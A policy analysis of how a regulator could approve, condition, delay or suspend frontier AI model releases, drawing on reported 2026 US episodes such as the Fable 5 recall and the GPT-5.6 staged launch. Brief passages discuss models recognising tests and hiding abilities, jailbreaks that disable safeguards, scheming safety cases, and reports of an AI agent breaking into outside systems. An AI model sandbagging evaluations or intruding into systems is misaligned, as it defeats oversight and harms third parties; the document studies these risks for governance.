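Chance matters most near the threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% will succeed in four or fewer of ten runs 38% of the time, so a law that simply compared the score with five out of ten would let it through that often.

A safety margin addresses this by setting the score that triggers the duty below the level of ability the law is meant to cover. The regulator could require approval unless the test rules out a true rate of 50% with 95% confidence. The highest score a model could get without needing approval would then depend on the number of runs.

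| Runs | Upper bound if every run fails | Most successes that still rule out 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 |
| 30 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 3% | 41 |

Under this rule, a model that succeeded in two of ten runs would narrowly miss release without approval, because a model with a true rate of 50% succeeds at most twice 5.5% of the time. The rule would also send some harmless models through the approval process. A model with a true rate of 30% is below the threshold, but it would avoid the process only 15% of the time with 10 runs, compared with 73% with 30 runs and over 99% with 100. Developers of models with middling success rates therefore have a good reason to ask for a longer test, and perhaps to pay for it.

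The statistical margin accounts only for chance, and a regulator may want more room for other errors. If testers think that better tools could double a model's success rate, they should try to rule out a rate of 25% instead of 50%. Ten failures in ten runs would not quite rule out 25%, but three or fewer successes in 30 runs would. The doubling is a guess, so the regulator should publish it and let developers challenge it.

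In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which expresses a safety margin in words rather than numbers. Under this wording, doubt is a reason to take precautions, but OpenAI's statement doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough to rule the level out.

### Other sources of error

More runs don't help if the model recognises the test. In April 2026, UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed test environment with some countermeasures in place. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently than it would in use, and in the worst case might hide what it can do. In December 2025, the institute published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting deliberate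 underperformance. Testers can also make their networks look more ordinary and compare the results with the model's performance elsewhere, but a low score still deserves less trust than the statistics alone would justify if the model knows it is being tested.

Leaked tasks can make a model seem more capable than it is. If a puzzle is public, its solution may be in the model's training data, and the model can then score well from memory. Publishing a detailed report, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy, helps outsiders check the work, but later models may then be trained on information about the network before they attack it. A developer could also train a model on similar tasks in good faith, which may improve its test score more than its ability elsewhere.

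Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's longest puzzles every time, so the institute could no longer measure the limit of its ability. Anthropic's tests of AI research also saturated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. However, both models may simply be near the top of the scale. Passing such a test can still be enough for a threshold decision if the test is hard enough to represent the danger. But a regulator can't use it to judge how far above the threshold a model is, which affects how strong the safeguards need to be.

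Testers can grade tasks by difficulty so that the hardest ones remain useful for measuring more capable models. The security company Irregular used four difficulty levels for tasks involving real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any at the highest level. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones, so tasks that are harder for people may not be harder for a model. A regulator that picked a level by its label could set the threshold in the wrong place.

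Finally, the developer may release a different model from the one the institute tested. After its April report, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, because a model with a steady 45% success rate would score three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, where the earlier one had got stuck. OpenAI, by contrast, tightened GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards between the test and the launch.

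An institute can check that the released model has the same weights as the one it tested by recording a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and comparing it with the released model's. The fingerprint would not cover the tools, the running time or the filters, so the developer would have to declare changes to those separately.

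## Making the release decision

A model that crosses the capability threshold needs approval, which the regulator can still grant. In the hospital example, Wren's test score implied $400 million of added harm a year, against a limit of $250 million. Suppose its maker offers Wren only through its own servers, where filters and account checks stop three-quarters of criminal attempts. The added harm then falls to $100 million, well below the limit. If the maker publishes the weights instead, criminals can remove the filters, and the added harm stays at $400 million, which is $150 million over the limit.

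The decision now depends on the three-quarters figure, which the capability evaluation didn't measure. The regulator therefore needs more than a test score.

### What goes in the file

A release decision needs the test report, evidence about safeguards, a safety case, and a plan for monitoring the model after release. The evidence about safeguards should cover how much time and skill testers needed to get past the filters, how soon the company noticed the testers, and how well the company protects the model's weights from theft.

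In the safety case, the developer uses all this to argue that the release is safe enough. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers in older safety-critical industries keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

For Wren, the main claim might be that a hosted release will add less than $250 million of ransomware damage a year. It could rest on three smaller claims: the safeguards stop three-quarters of criminal attempts, criminals can't steal the weights, and the firm will spot and block a new jailbreak within a week. If a tester then finds a jailbreak that works on most requests, the first of these fails, and so does the main claim. With only a list of test results, it would be harder to see which finding should change the decision. But the developer writes the safety case and will leave out any danger it hasn't thought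 of, so the regulator should assign someone to argue against release.

A developer can also write a safety case without using it to decide whether to release a model. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against their developer's wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had relied on it when releasing Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. An approval law could prevent this by requiring the regulator to cite the claims it accepted in its written decision.

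*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that nobody can justify a decision to deploy or not to deploy a system without sufficiently understanding the system in its context and the case for its safety. One simple check would be to ask the official who signs the approval which claim in the safety case is weakest and what evidence would make them withdraw it.

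The EU already collects much of this file. Developers who sign its Code of Practice send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* adds that the developer must be able to show why the remaining risks are acceptable. An approval regime could use the same report, but the AI Office would have to agree with it before the model could be released.

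The monitoring plan should set out what the company will log, which incidents it will report and how fast, and what would make it withdraw the model. The plan should also include regular checks that the safeguards are running, since Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its biological filters were off for some contractors.

### Five possible outcomes

The regulator can approve the release, approve it with conditions, limit it to selected users at first, postpone it, or refuse it.

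Conditions work best when an outsider can check them. It would be fairly easy to inspect whether a developer verifies the identity of anyone who uses the model to scan networks. If the condition were only to "take reasonable steps against misuse", people would disagree about whether the developer had met it.

Early access for selected users makes the most sense when the concern is a model's hacking ability, because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, so the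 regulator should tie the length of early access to progress on the fixes. The case is weaker for biology, where a few months' head start may not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Early access also gives the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors, which is a good reason to publish the rules for choosing them.

The regulator should postpone a release when the developer can fix the fault or when there is a gap in the evidence. It should list what is missing and set a date for the next decision. It should refuse a release only when no available safeguard would bring the risk under the limit, as with publishing Wren's weights. Even then, it would be refusing only that form of release, and the firm could still apply to offer Wren as a hosted service.

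### Time limits and the queue

The US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The public can wait longer than 30 days because, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) notes, general release typically comes after the partner stage.

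*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a mandatory 30-day review. Rasser expects it to add little delay because it would mostly run alongside the testing that companies already do. That is plausible for the capability test, since GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy typically took less than a day and testers can start many runs at once. Attacking the safeguards and judging the safety case take skilled people's time and probably account for most of the 30 days.

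A limit that is comfortable for one model can be much too short when several arrive together. The average number of reviews open at once equals the number of models arriving per day multiplied by the days each review takes. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. If all four had needed approval:

30-day review: 4 ÷ 49 × 30 = 2.4 reviews open at once

45-day review: 4 ÷ 49 × 45 = 3.7 reviews open at once

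Five developers releasing at that pace would have, on average, about 12 reviews open at once under the shorter limit and 18 under the longer one. If each review occupies three people full-time, the regulator would need about 37 testers under the shorter limit and 55 under the longer one. Rasser puts CAISI's entire staff at roughly 30. The workload would also sometimes exceed these averages. If Google's launches came at random times, Google alone would have five or more reviews open about a tenth of the time.

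A regulator's backlog keeps growing as long as models arrive faster than it can review them. If it had two teams that each finished one review every 30 days, Google's models alone would add one model to the backlog every 67 days.

Extending the deadline makes the queue longer unless the extra days let each tester handle more models. Reducing the work is better. The early notice under the screening rule helps because testers can start on unfinished versions. Accredited outside evaluators could run some of the standard tests. Reviewing only what has changed since the last approved model would probably reduce the work most.

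Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests a suitable dividing line for a related duty, the publication of system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. A developer would publish a new card if the model was materially more capable in a dangerous area than its predecessors or had materially weaker safeguards. The EU's Code similarly relaxes a publication duty for models that are "similarly safe or safer", according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If two of Google's four models had qualified for a short check that took almost no staff time, the average number of full reviews open under a 30-day limit would have dropped to 1.2. Each new model must be compared with the last one that the regulator fully tested, or small improvements could add up without being examined.

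### What silence should mean

Even a regulator that manages its queue well will sometimes miss a deadline. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would then let the developer release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. A developer could also submit several models at once, knowing that the testers couldn't finish testing them all in time.

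If no response from the regulator counts as a refusal, the regulator has little reason to hurry. People are more likely to blame officials for an attack than for a delay, and an official who wants a favour from a company could pressure it by not reviewing its application.

If the regulator misses its deadline, the better default depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A hosted model could be released with the safeguards its developer proposed, because the regulator can still order changes or withdrawal. Open weights should not be published without the regulator's approval, because nobody can take the copies back. Mark and Scher expect US courts to require a prompt decision, and blocking publication by default might not meet that requirement. The regulator might therefore have to ask a judge for more time once its deadline passed.

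In either case, the law needs to specify when the review period starts. The regulator could have five working days to tell the developer what is missing from the file, after which the file would count as complete. Without such a rule, a regulator that was running late could gain time by repeatedly requesting more documents.

### What counts as a release

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. It excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Outside testers need that exception, but a company could stretch it to cover a "preview" with 100,000 customers, a gap like the one thalidomide exposed in drug law. Capping the number of outside users allowed under the exception would close most of this gap.

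An approval should also state how the developer may distribute the model, since Wren is acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download. A draft statute by Dean Ball separates hosted access, open-weight release and distribution on users' own devices. A regulator should be cautious about on-device distribution, because users may be able to extract the weights from a phone or laptop.

Developers change their models constantly, and a regime that demanded full approval for every change would soon clog its own queue. These rules would limit the work to changes that could affect the decision:

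| Change to an approved model | What should follow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | Fresh approval | Hosted safeguards no longer apply |
| Further training | A new capability test, then approval if the score rises materially | The dangerous ability may have grown |
| New tools, longer running time or teams of agents | The same | The same weights may now do more |
| Weaker filters or wider access | Review of the safeguards only | The model's raw ability is unchanged |
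| A bug fix or compressed copy | Notice, with a check that refusals still work | A large gain in ability is unlikely |
| A service that lets customers fine-tune the model | One approval for the service | The developer can still monitor what customers do |
| Another firm fine-tunes published weights | That firm tests its own version | The original developer has no control over it |

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" covers several of these changes and can include releasing weights or adding a feature. But a change counts only if it "necessitates" a new risk assessment, so a developer can't use the definition to decide whether a new assessment is needed. The bill leaves the criteria to later regulations.

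The table's last rule follows Ball's draft, in which anyone who fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of the new version. This rule would work for a company but hardly for thousands of hobbyists, many of whom will never have heard of the law. The regulator therefore has to consider the changes they could make before the weights are released. Its testers should spend a realistic sum on fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task, and use the fine-tuned model's score in the decision.

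### Testing before internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why a developer's internal version of a model can be more dangerous than the public one. Companies often run the internal version without the refusals trained into the public version, and may let it change their code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Customers, journalists and rivals can't see any of this.

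The law covers internal use unevenly. Kwon and Casper found that California's and New York's laws cover extensive internal use but don't define "extensively", and that a 2025 federal bill would enforce its rules only once a company released a system externally. They read the EU's AI Act as probably covering models that a company puts into service for its own use. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), whether and how far the Act covers such models is one of the hardest questions about it.

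The argument for testing models before internal use is that some harm can happen before release. Thieves could take a model that has no filters, or the model could act against its own developer. A company could also use the model to speed up AI research and build a far more capable one before any outsider has examined the first. Helen Toner objected that a release gate does not address these dangers.

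The main argument against requiring approval before internal use is practical. Internal use has no clear start date, unlike a release, because researchers try out unfinished versions during training. They also have to use a model to find out whether it is safe. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems change continuously, so an assessment soon describes a version the company no longer runs. If a developer updated its internal model every week and each update needed a 30-day review, it would soon have four or five reviews open at once, before it had released anything.

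*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an earlier checkpoint. Companies would at first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval to start. A review would fit more easily at this stage because a large training run has a clear start date and a long planning period. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the regulator would again have to judge Heron and Wren largely by their size.

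Whether to require approval before internal use should depend on the threshold. The hospital threshold concerns criminals, who can't use an internal model unless they steal it or an employee helps them, so strict security rules are enough until release. For automated AI research and loss of control, internal use is itself the danger, so a review at release comes too late. A regulator could require a company to get approval before letting a model above either of those thresholds change the company's code or start training runs without a person agreeing to each step. Because the company has to grant the model that permission deliberately, the rule would have a clear starting point, which internal use otherwise lacks.

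After that, inspection would work better than repeated approvals. Kwon and Casper cite the US nuclear regulator, whose inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. Anthropic's framework would instead have companies report publicly on their substantially riskier internal models at least every six months, which is a long gap for a company that can release four models in seven weeks.

### Suspending a released model

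Even a careful regulator will approve some models whose safeguards later fail. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for less than three weeks, after reports of a jailbreak. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes rules for future suspensions. The government would publish its criteria in advance and make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a model. It would send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless renewed with new evidence.

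To test these rules against a fast-moving threat, suppose that on a Friday evening someone posts a prompt that disables the cyber safeguards on a hosted model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. A gang with $10,000 could start about 60 attacks that night at Astra's median cost of $168 a run. About half of the successful attacks would finish by Saturday lunchtime at Astra's median speed.

Most of the proposal would cause little delay, because officials can write a short finding in a few hours, notify Congress after acting, and use published criteria instead of inventing a standard overnight. The problem is the word "ongoing", because nobody has been harmed by Friday evening and the government would have to wait for the first hospitals to close. With a biological weapon, it might have to wait until people fell ill.

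The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it lets the Secretary of Commerce act on an "impending" catastrophic risk and skip advance notice if there is no time to give it. But it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. At $50 million of damage per hospital, a gang would have to close more than 20 hospitals in one incident to meet the damage threshold.

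The renewal rule also needs to change. If the developer hasn't fixed the flaw after 30 days, the danger may be as great as before, but there may be no new evidence of it. The House bill's renewal test would cover this case because it requires a fresh finding based on the current facts.

A suspension doesn't have to cut off every user. Rasser proposes a scale of responses that runs from a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, would have the government first tell the company about a jailbreak in confidence and give it a set time to repair its safeguards. That approach suits a minor flaw, but in the Friday case the regulator should block the hacking features immediately, then check the claim within Rasser's 72-hour limit for emergency reviews. He thinks 72 hours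 is feasible because the testers would already hold results from before the release, which is another benefit of an approval file.

Political misuse is a harder test of these safeguards. An administration that wants to punish a company might find a real but minor jailbreak in its model. Public criteria and a written finding would help, since a judge could check the finding against the criteria. Notice to Congress would help if the committees were willing to confront the president, which is less likely when the president's party controls them. The 30-day expiry would help least. The Fable 5 suspension ended well before 30 days, but customers had already lost access and learned that it could happen again.

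The House bill leaves a larger gap. A company has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary who issued the order, or an officer the Secretary picks, then has 30 days to decide. Courts can review a provisional order only if a final order follows, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend the evidence before a judge. But the bill also makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Without such a clause, officials could avoid the Atlantic Council's safeguards by using export controls again.

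Quick access to a court would prevent misuse better than a shorter expiry date. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency would have to sue to impose any restriction, though in emergencies it could issue temporary orders that end after a set period unless a court upholds them. If that period were seven days, the government could still act immediately but would have to show a judge its evidence within a week.

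Anthropic's framework would also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. Maldonado would go further and require the government to show, before restricting an American model, that the ability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign models. A judge should hear evidence on this, because it can expose a pretext. But requiring that proof in every case would be too generous to developers, since two hosted models with the same dangerous flaw may both need restricting.

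Appeals against a refusal before release can take a little longer than appeals after release, because no hospital or business depends on the model yet. The regulator should state what would change its decision, as the House bill requires for suspension orders, and answer a revised application quickly. The bill allows 14 days for a request to lift an order. A technical panel could settle disputes about test scores and leave legal questions to a court.

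Developers will appeal only against decisions that are too strict. If the regulator approves a model that the regulator's own testers consider dangerous, the developer has no reason to appeal and the public may never find out. The law could therefore require the regulator to publish a summary of each approval, including any dissent from the testers.

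## How the United States reviewed models in 2026

No American law provided for a release decision of this kind when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic itself decided not to release the model publicly because of its hacking ability, and offered it to a small group of partners such as banks and big technology companies. By 2 June, Anthropic had added another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026).

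Government testing at the time relied on agreements that NIST, the standards agency, had made with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but didn't cover every frontier developer or make the testing transparent to the public.

Mythos Preview made officials want more than that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what it could do to the financial sector, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Officials then argued for weeks over how strict and how compulsory a testing programme should be. President Trump shelved one version of the executive order. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, he signed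 a reduced version less than two weeks later, after aides persuaded him that the administration couldn't put off a framework indefinitely.

### Executive Order 14409

The 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build two things. One was a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, makes that determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency.

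The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model in development counted as covered. If it did, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with the government. The order does not limit how long the partner stage lasts.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models.

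The order includes a capability threshold and a test, but it doesn't provide for a decision on whether a model can be released. It doesn't specify what officials should do if they find a model dangerous, which safeguards would make a release acceptable, or when the developer is entitled to an answer. Under section 5(c), nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a company that waited longer than 30 days couldn't rely on it to end the wait.

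The Congressional Research Service said coverage could have gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials set narrow criteria, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that a federal store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

### The recall of Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export law, to direct Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, the public Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because US law treats giving a foreign national controlled technology as an export even if nothing leaves the country.

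Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The directive followed reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It argued that other public models could do the same things, and that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The Atlantic Council reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter that the capability was not unusual.

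Officials gave a different account. One told Politico anonymously that the controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Another blamed Anthropic's refusal to fix the flaws, according to Digital Today. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had rejected requests to fix the flaws or halt the model.

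Both accounts could be partly true, since hours of phone calls could have come before a letter that gave no details. But the government published no finding, so outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw was or whether Anthropic had a fair chance to repair it. A few hours is very little time to change a safeguard and test it.

The government could also examine Fable 5 before launch. Anthropic says that US officials, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards in the weeks before release. The company said at launch that the safeguards were not perfect. But because there was no formal release decision, nobody had recorded which weaknesses the government would accept, so Anthropic had no record to cite when officials decided that one of them was unacceptable.

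Negotiations lasted more than two weeks. In late June officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to DW. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Only approved US organisations could still use Mythos 5. In his letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. For anyone designing an approval regime, the promise about future models matters most, because Anthropic got an existing product back partly by agreeing to involve the government in products it hadn't released yet.

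### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, asked it to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This was a sort of capability trigger, but the standard was a competitor's model, and nobody outside the government knew how close to it a model had to come.

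The limited preview began on 26 June. Accounts differ on how much say officials had over which customers took part. OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government first had to clear each customer. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said that the company sent officials a list and got feedback on it, and that they couldn't share details of how the White House approved the names.

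CAISI then ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. A source confirmed on 7 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day. OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

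Thirteen days is well under the 30 in the order, and far less than the years that aircraft certification takes. The review itself took longer, since OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before 12 June. Still, the 13 days are some evidence against the claim that any government check before release must set a developer back many months. The uncertainty may have been harder to plan around than the delay, because OpenAI had no published rule on whose agreement would be enough. Two White House offices had made the request, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, and CAISI did the testing.

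### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the framework by its deadline of 1 August, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August they briefed invited companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House did not plan to publish the text, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation still did not know what it contained. Companies at the briefing could not scan or photograph the final version. They had seen and marked up an earlier draft, but by September they were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

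In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, people briefed on the meetings described the main terms. A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risks". During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Various administration officials would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

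Fortune (2026) reported that officials also asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, though in July they had apparently been open to early versions. Testing close to launch makes it more likely that customers get the model that was tested, but it also leaves the developer the least time to act on a serious finding.

Under the order, a model qualifies based on how well it can hack. The reported definition instead uses "state-of-the-art", a relative standard, so a model could stop qualifying as rivals improved without becoming any less dangerous.

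The word "closed" creates a bigger gap because it exempts open-weight models, and the framework is not supposed to restrict them after release. The maker of Wren, the small hacking model in the earlier examples, could therefore avoid review by publishing the model's weights, which is the only form of release that nobody can undo.

A practical argument for exempting open-weight models is that a voluntary framework works on companies that want good relations with the US government, and some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them. This argument doesn't explain why the framework also leaves out American developers of open-weight models, who could have volunteered.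 Officials seem to have had doubts about the exemption too. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that they said at the August briefing they were considering adding open-weight models.

The framework also lacked a process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before release. One such incident had already occurred, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. A 30-day review near launch does little about harm that a model causes during development.

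In early September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenched the biggest laboratories and left everyone else to work without knowing its contents. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. By then OpenAI had released Astra, the first model to reach the company's own Critical level for hacking. Sources told Axios the same week that it was still unclear how a company should start a review, who would see the model, and which models counted. One described the government's definition of those models as telling companies "you know what I mean".

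The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what this left unclear, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, relies on the companies to check themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start. Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

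Independent auditors could find problems that a company's own staff miss or play down, but the company can legally ignore the auditors. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the weak point was the executives' response to the warnings, and more auditing would help only if someone had to act on the findings.

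The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which allows for stricter rules later. It also leaves the Commerce Department free to use export controls again.

### Whether this was licensing

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, argued when Trump signed the June order that its voluntary programme would be compulsory in practice. By 26 June he believed he had been proved right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a licence.

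In a piece for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did, because the administration was now determining what standards models had to meet, who got them early and when the public could have them. He reads the Fable 5 directive as an implicit threat to every other developer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime" to Semafor. The two agree on this even though Conner wants Congress to regulate frontier models and Thierer was complaining about burdensome regulation.

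The government says that companies take part voluntarily and that officials approve nothing. It also says that it used export controls once, as a last resort, and has no plan to extend them to other companies. The three episodes fit this account to different degrees.

| Model | Who restricted it | Legal force | Who chose the early users | How the restriction eased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April | Anthropic | None | Anthropic | Anthropic added more partners |
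| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June | Commerce Department | Export-control directive | Officials, for Mythos 5 | Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic accepted terms |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None | OpenAI, with feedback from officials | OpenAI announced a public launch after CAISI's tests |

"Licensing" almost literally describes what happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, so the company had needed one for the previous 18 days.

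Section 3(c) of the order did not prevent this, because it provides only that section 3 does not authorise a licensing requirement, and the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from other law. The White House official who cited the order as a bar on mandatory licensing overstated its effect.

GPT-5.6 is a harder case. No law stopped OpenAI from launching to everyone on 26 June, so the government is right on the narrow legal question. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called the limited launch "bad news" and attributed it to the government's request. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its two newest products, and it could not safely assume that refusing carried no risk. Fear can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI was already cooperating on the release before the directive to Anthropic, and Altman told staff that he expected a wide release a couple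 of weeks later, so the company may have agreed because the delay seemed minor.

The "last resort" argument doesn't answer the critics' main point. A power used only once can still influence every later negotiation if companies believe officials would use it again. The assurance that other companies were safe would be more credible if the government had published the conditions under which it would reconsider.

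On the other hand, a real licensing regime applies to everyone who does the licensed activity, and this one didn't cover developers of open-weight models or, in practice, most companies with weaker models. Of the legal forms compared earlier, it most resembles a power to stop a release, with the leading developers giving notice and waiting so that officials would not use that power. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what Anthropic and OpenAI experienced in June and early July, but not the American industry as a whole. The secrecy after August makes it difficult to tell how much pressure remained.

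Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to the lack of rules. In his hypothetical examples, the White House could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, or hold back a model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested go ahead. Without rules, officials who had acted properly would also have no way to prove it.

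### Lessons for a statute

The June order classified only the benchmarking process, but the White House also withheld the definition of a covered model, the review procedure and the rules for choosing trusted partners. It's hard to see how publishing these would help an attacker. The secrecy is also self-defeating in a voluntary scheme, because firms may decline a review they know too little about, as people in the industry told Semafor. The Atlantic Council would keep only some technical details classified. It also wants CAISI rather than the NSA to lead the evaluations, partly out of the same concern for openness.

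The order's threshold also covers only hacking, which was the obvious choice in June, after Mythos Preview, and which testers can measure more directly than most other dangers. A cyber threshold would probably cover most general-purpose frontier models, because models that improve at one kind of technical work tend to improve at others. But it would miss a specialised biology model that can't hack, and officials who reviewed a general model because of its hacking ability might never test it on pathogens. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have separate thresholds for biology and AI research, so their written policies cover more dangers than the government's does. The framework's "national security risks" could include a biological weapon, but nobody has defined the phrase, so developers can't use it to prepare for a test.

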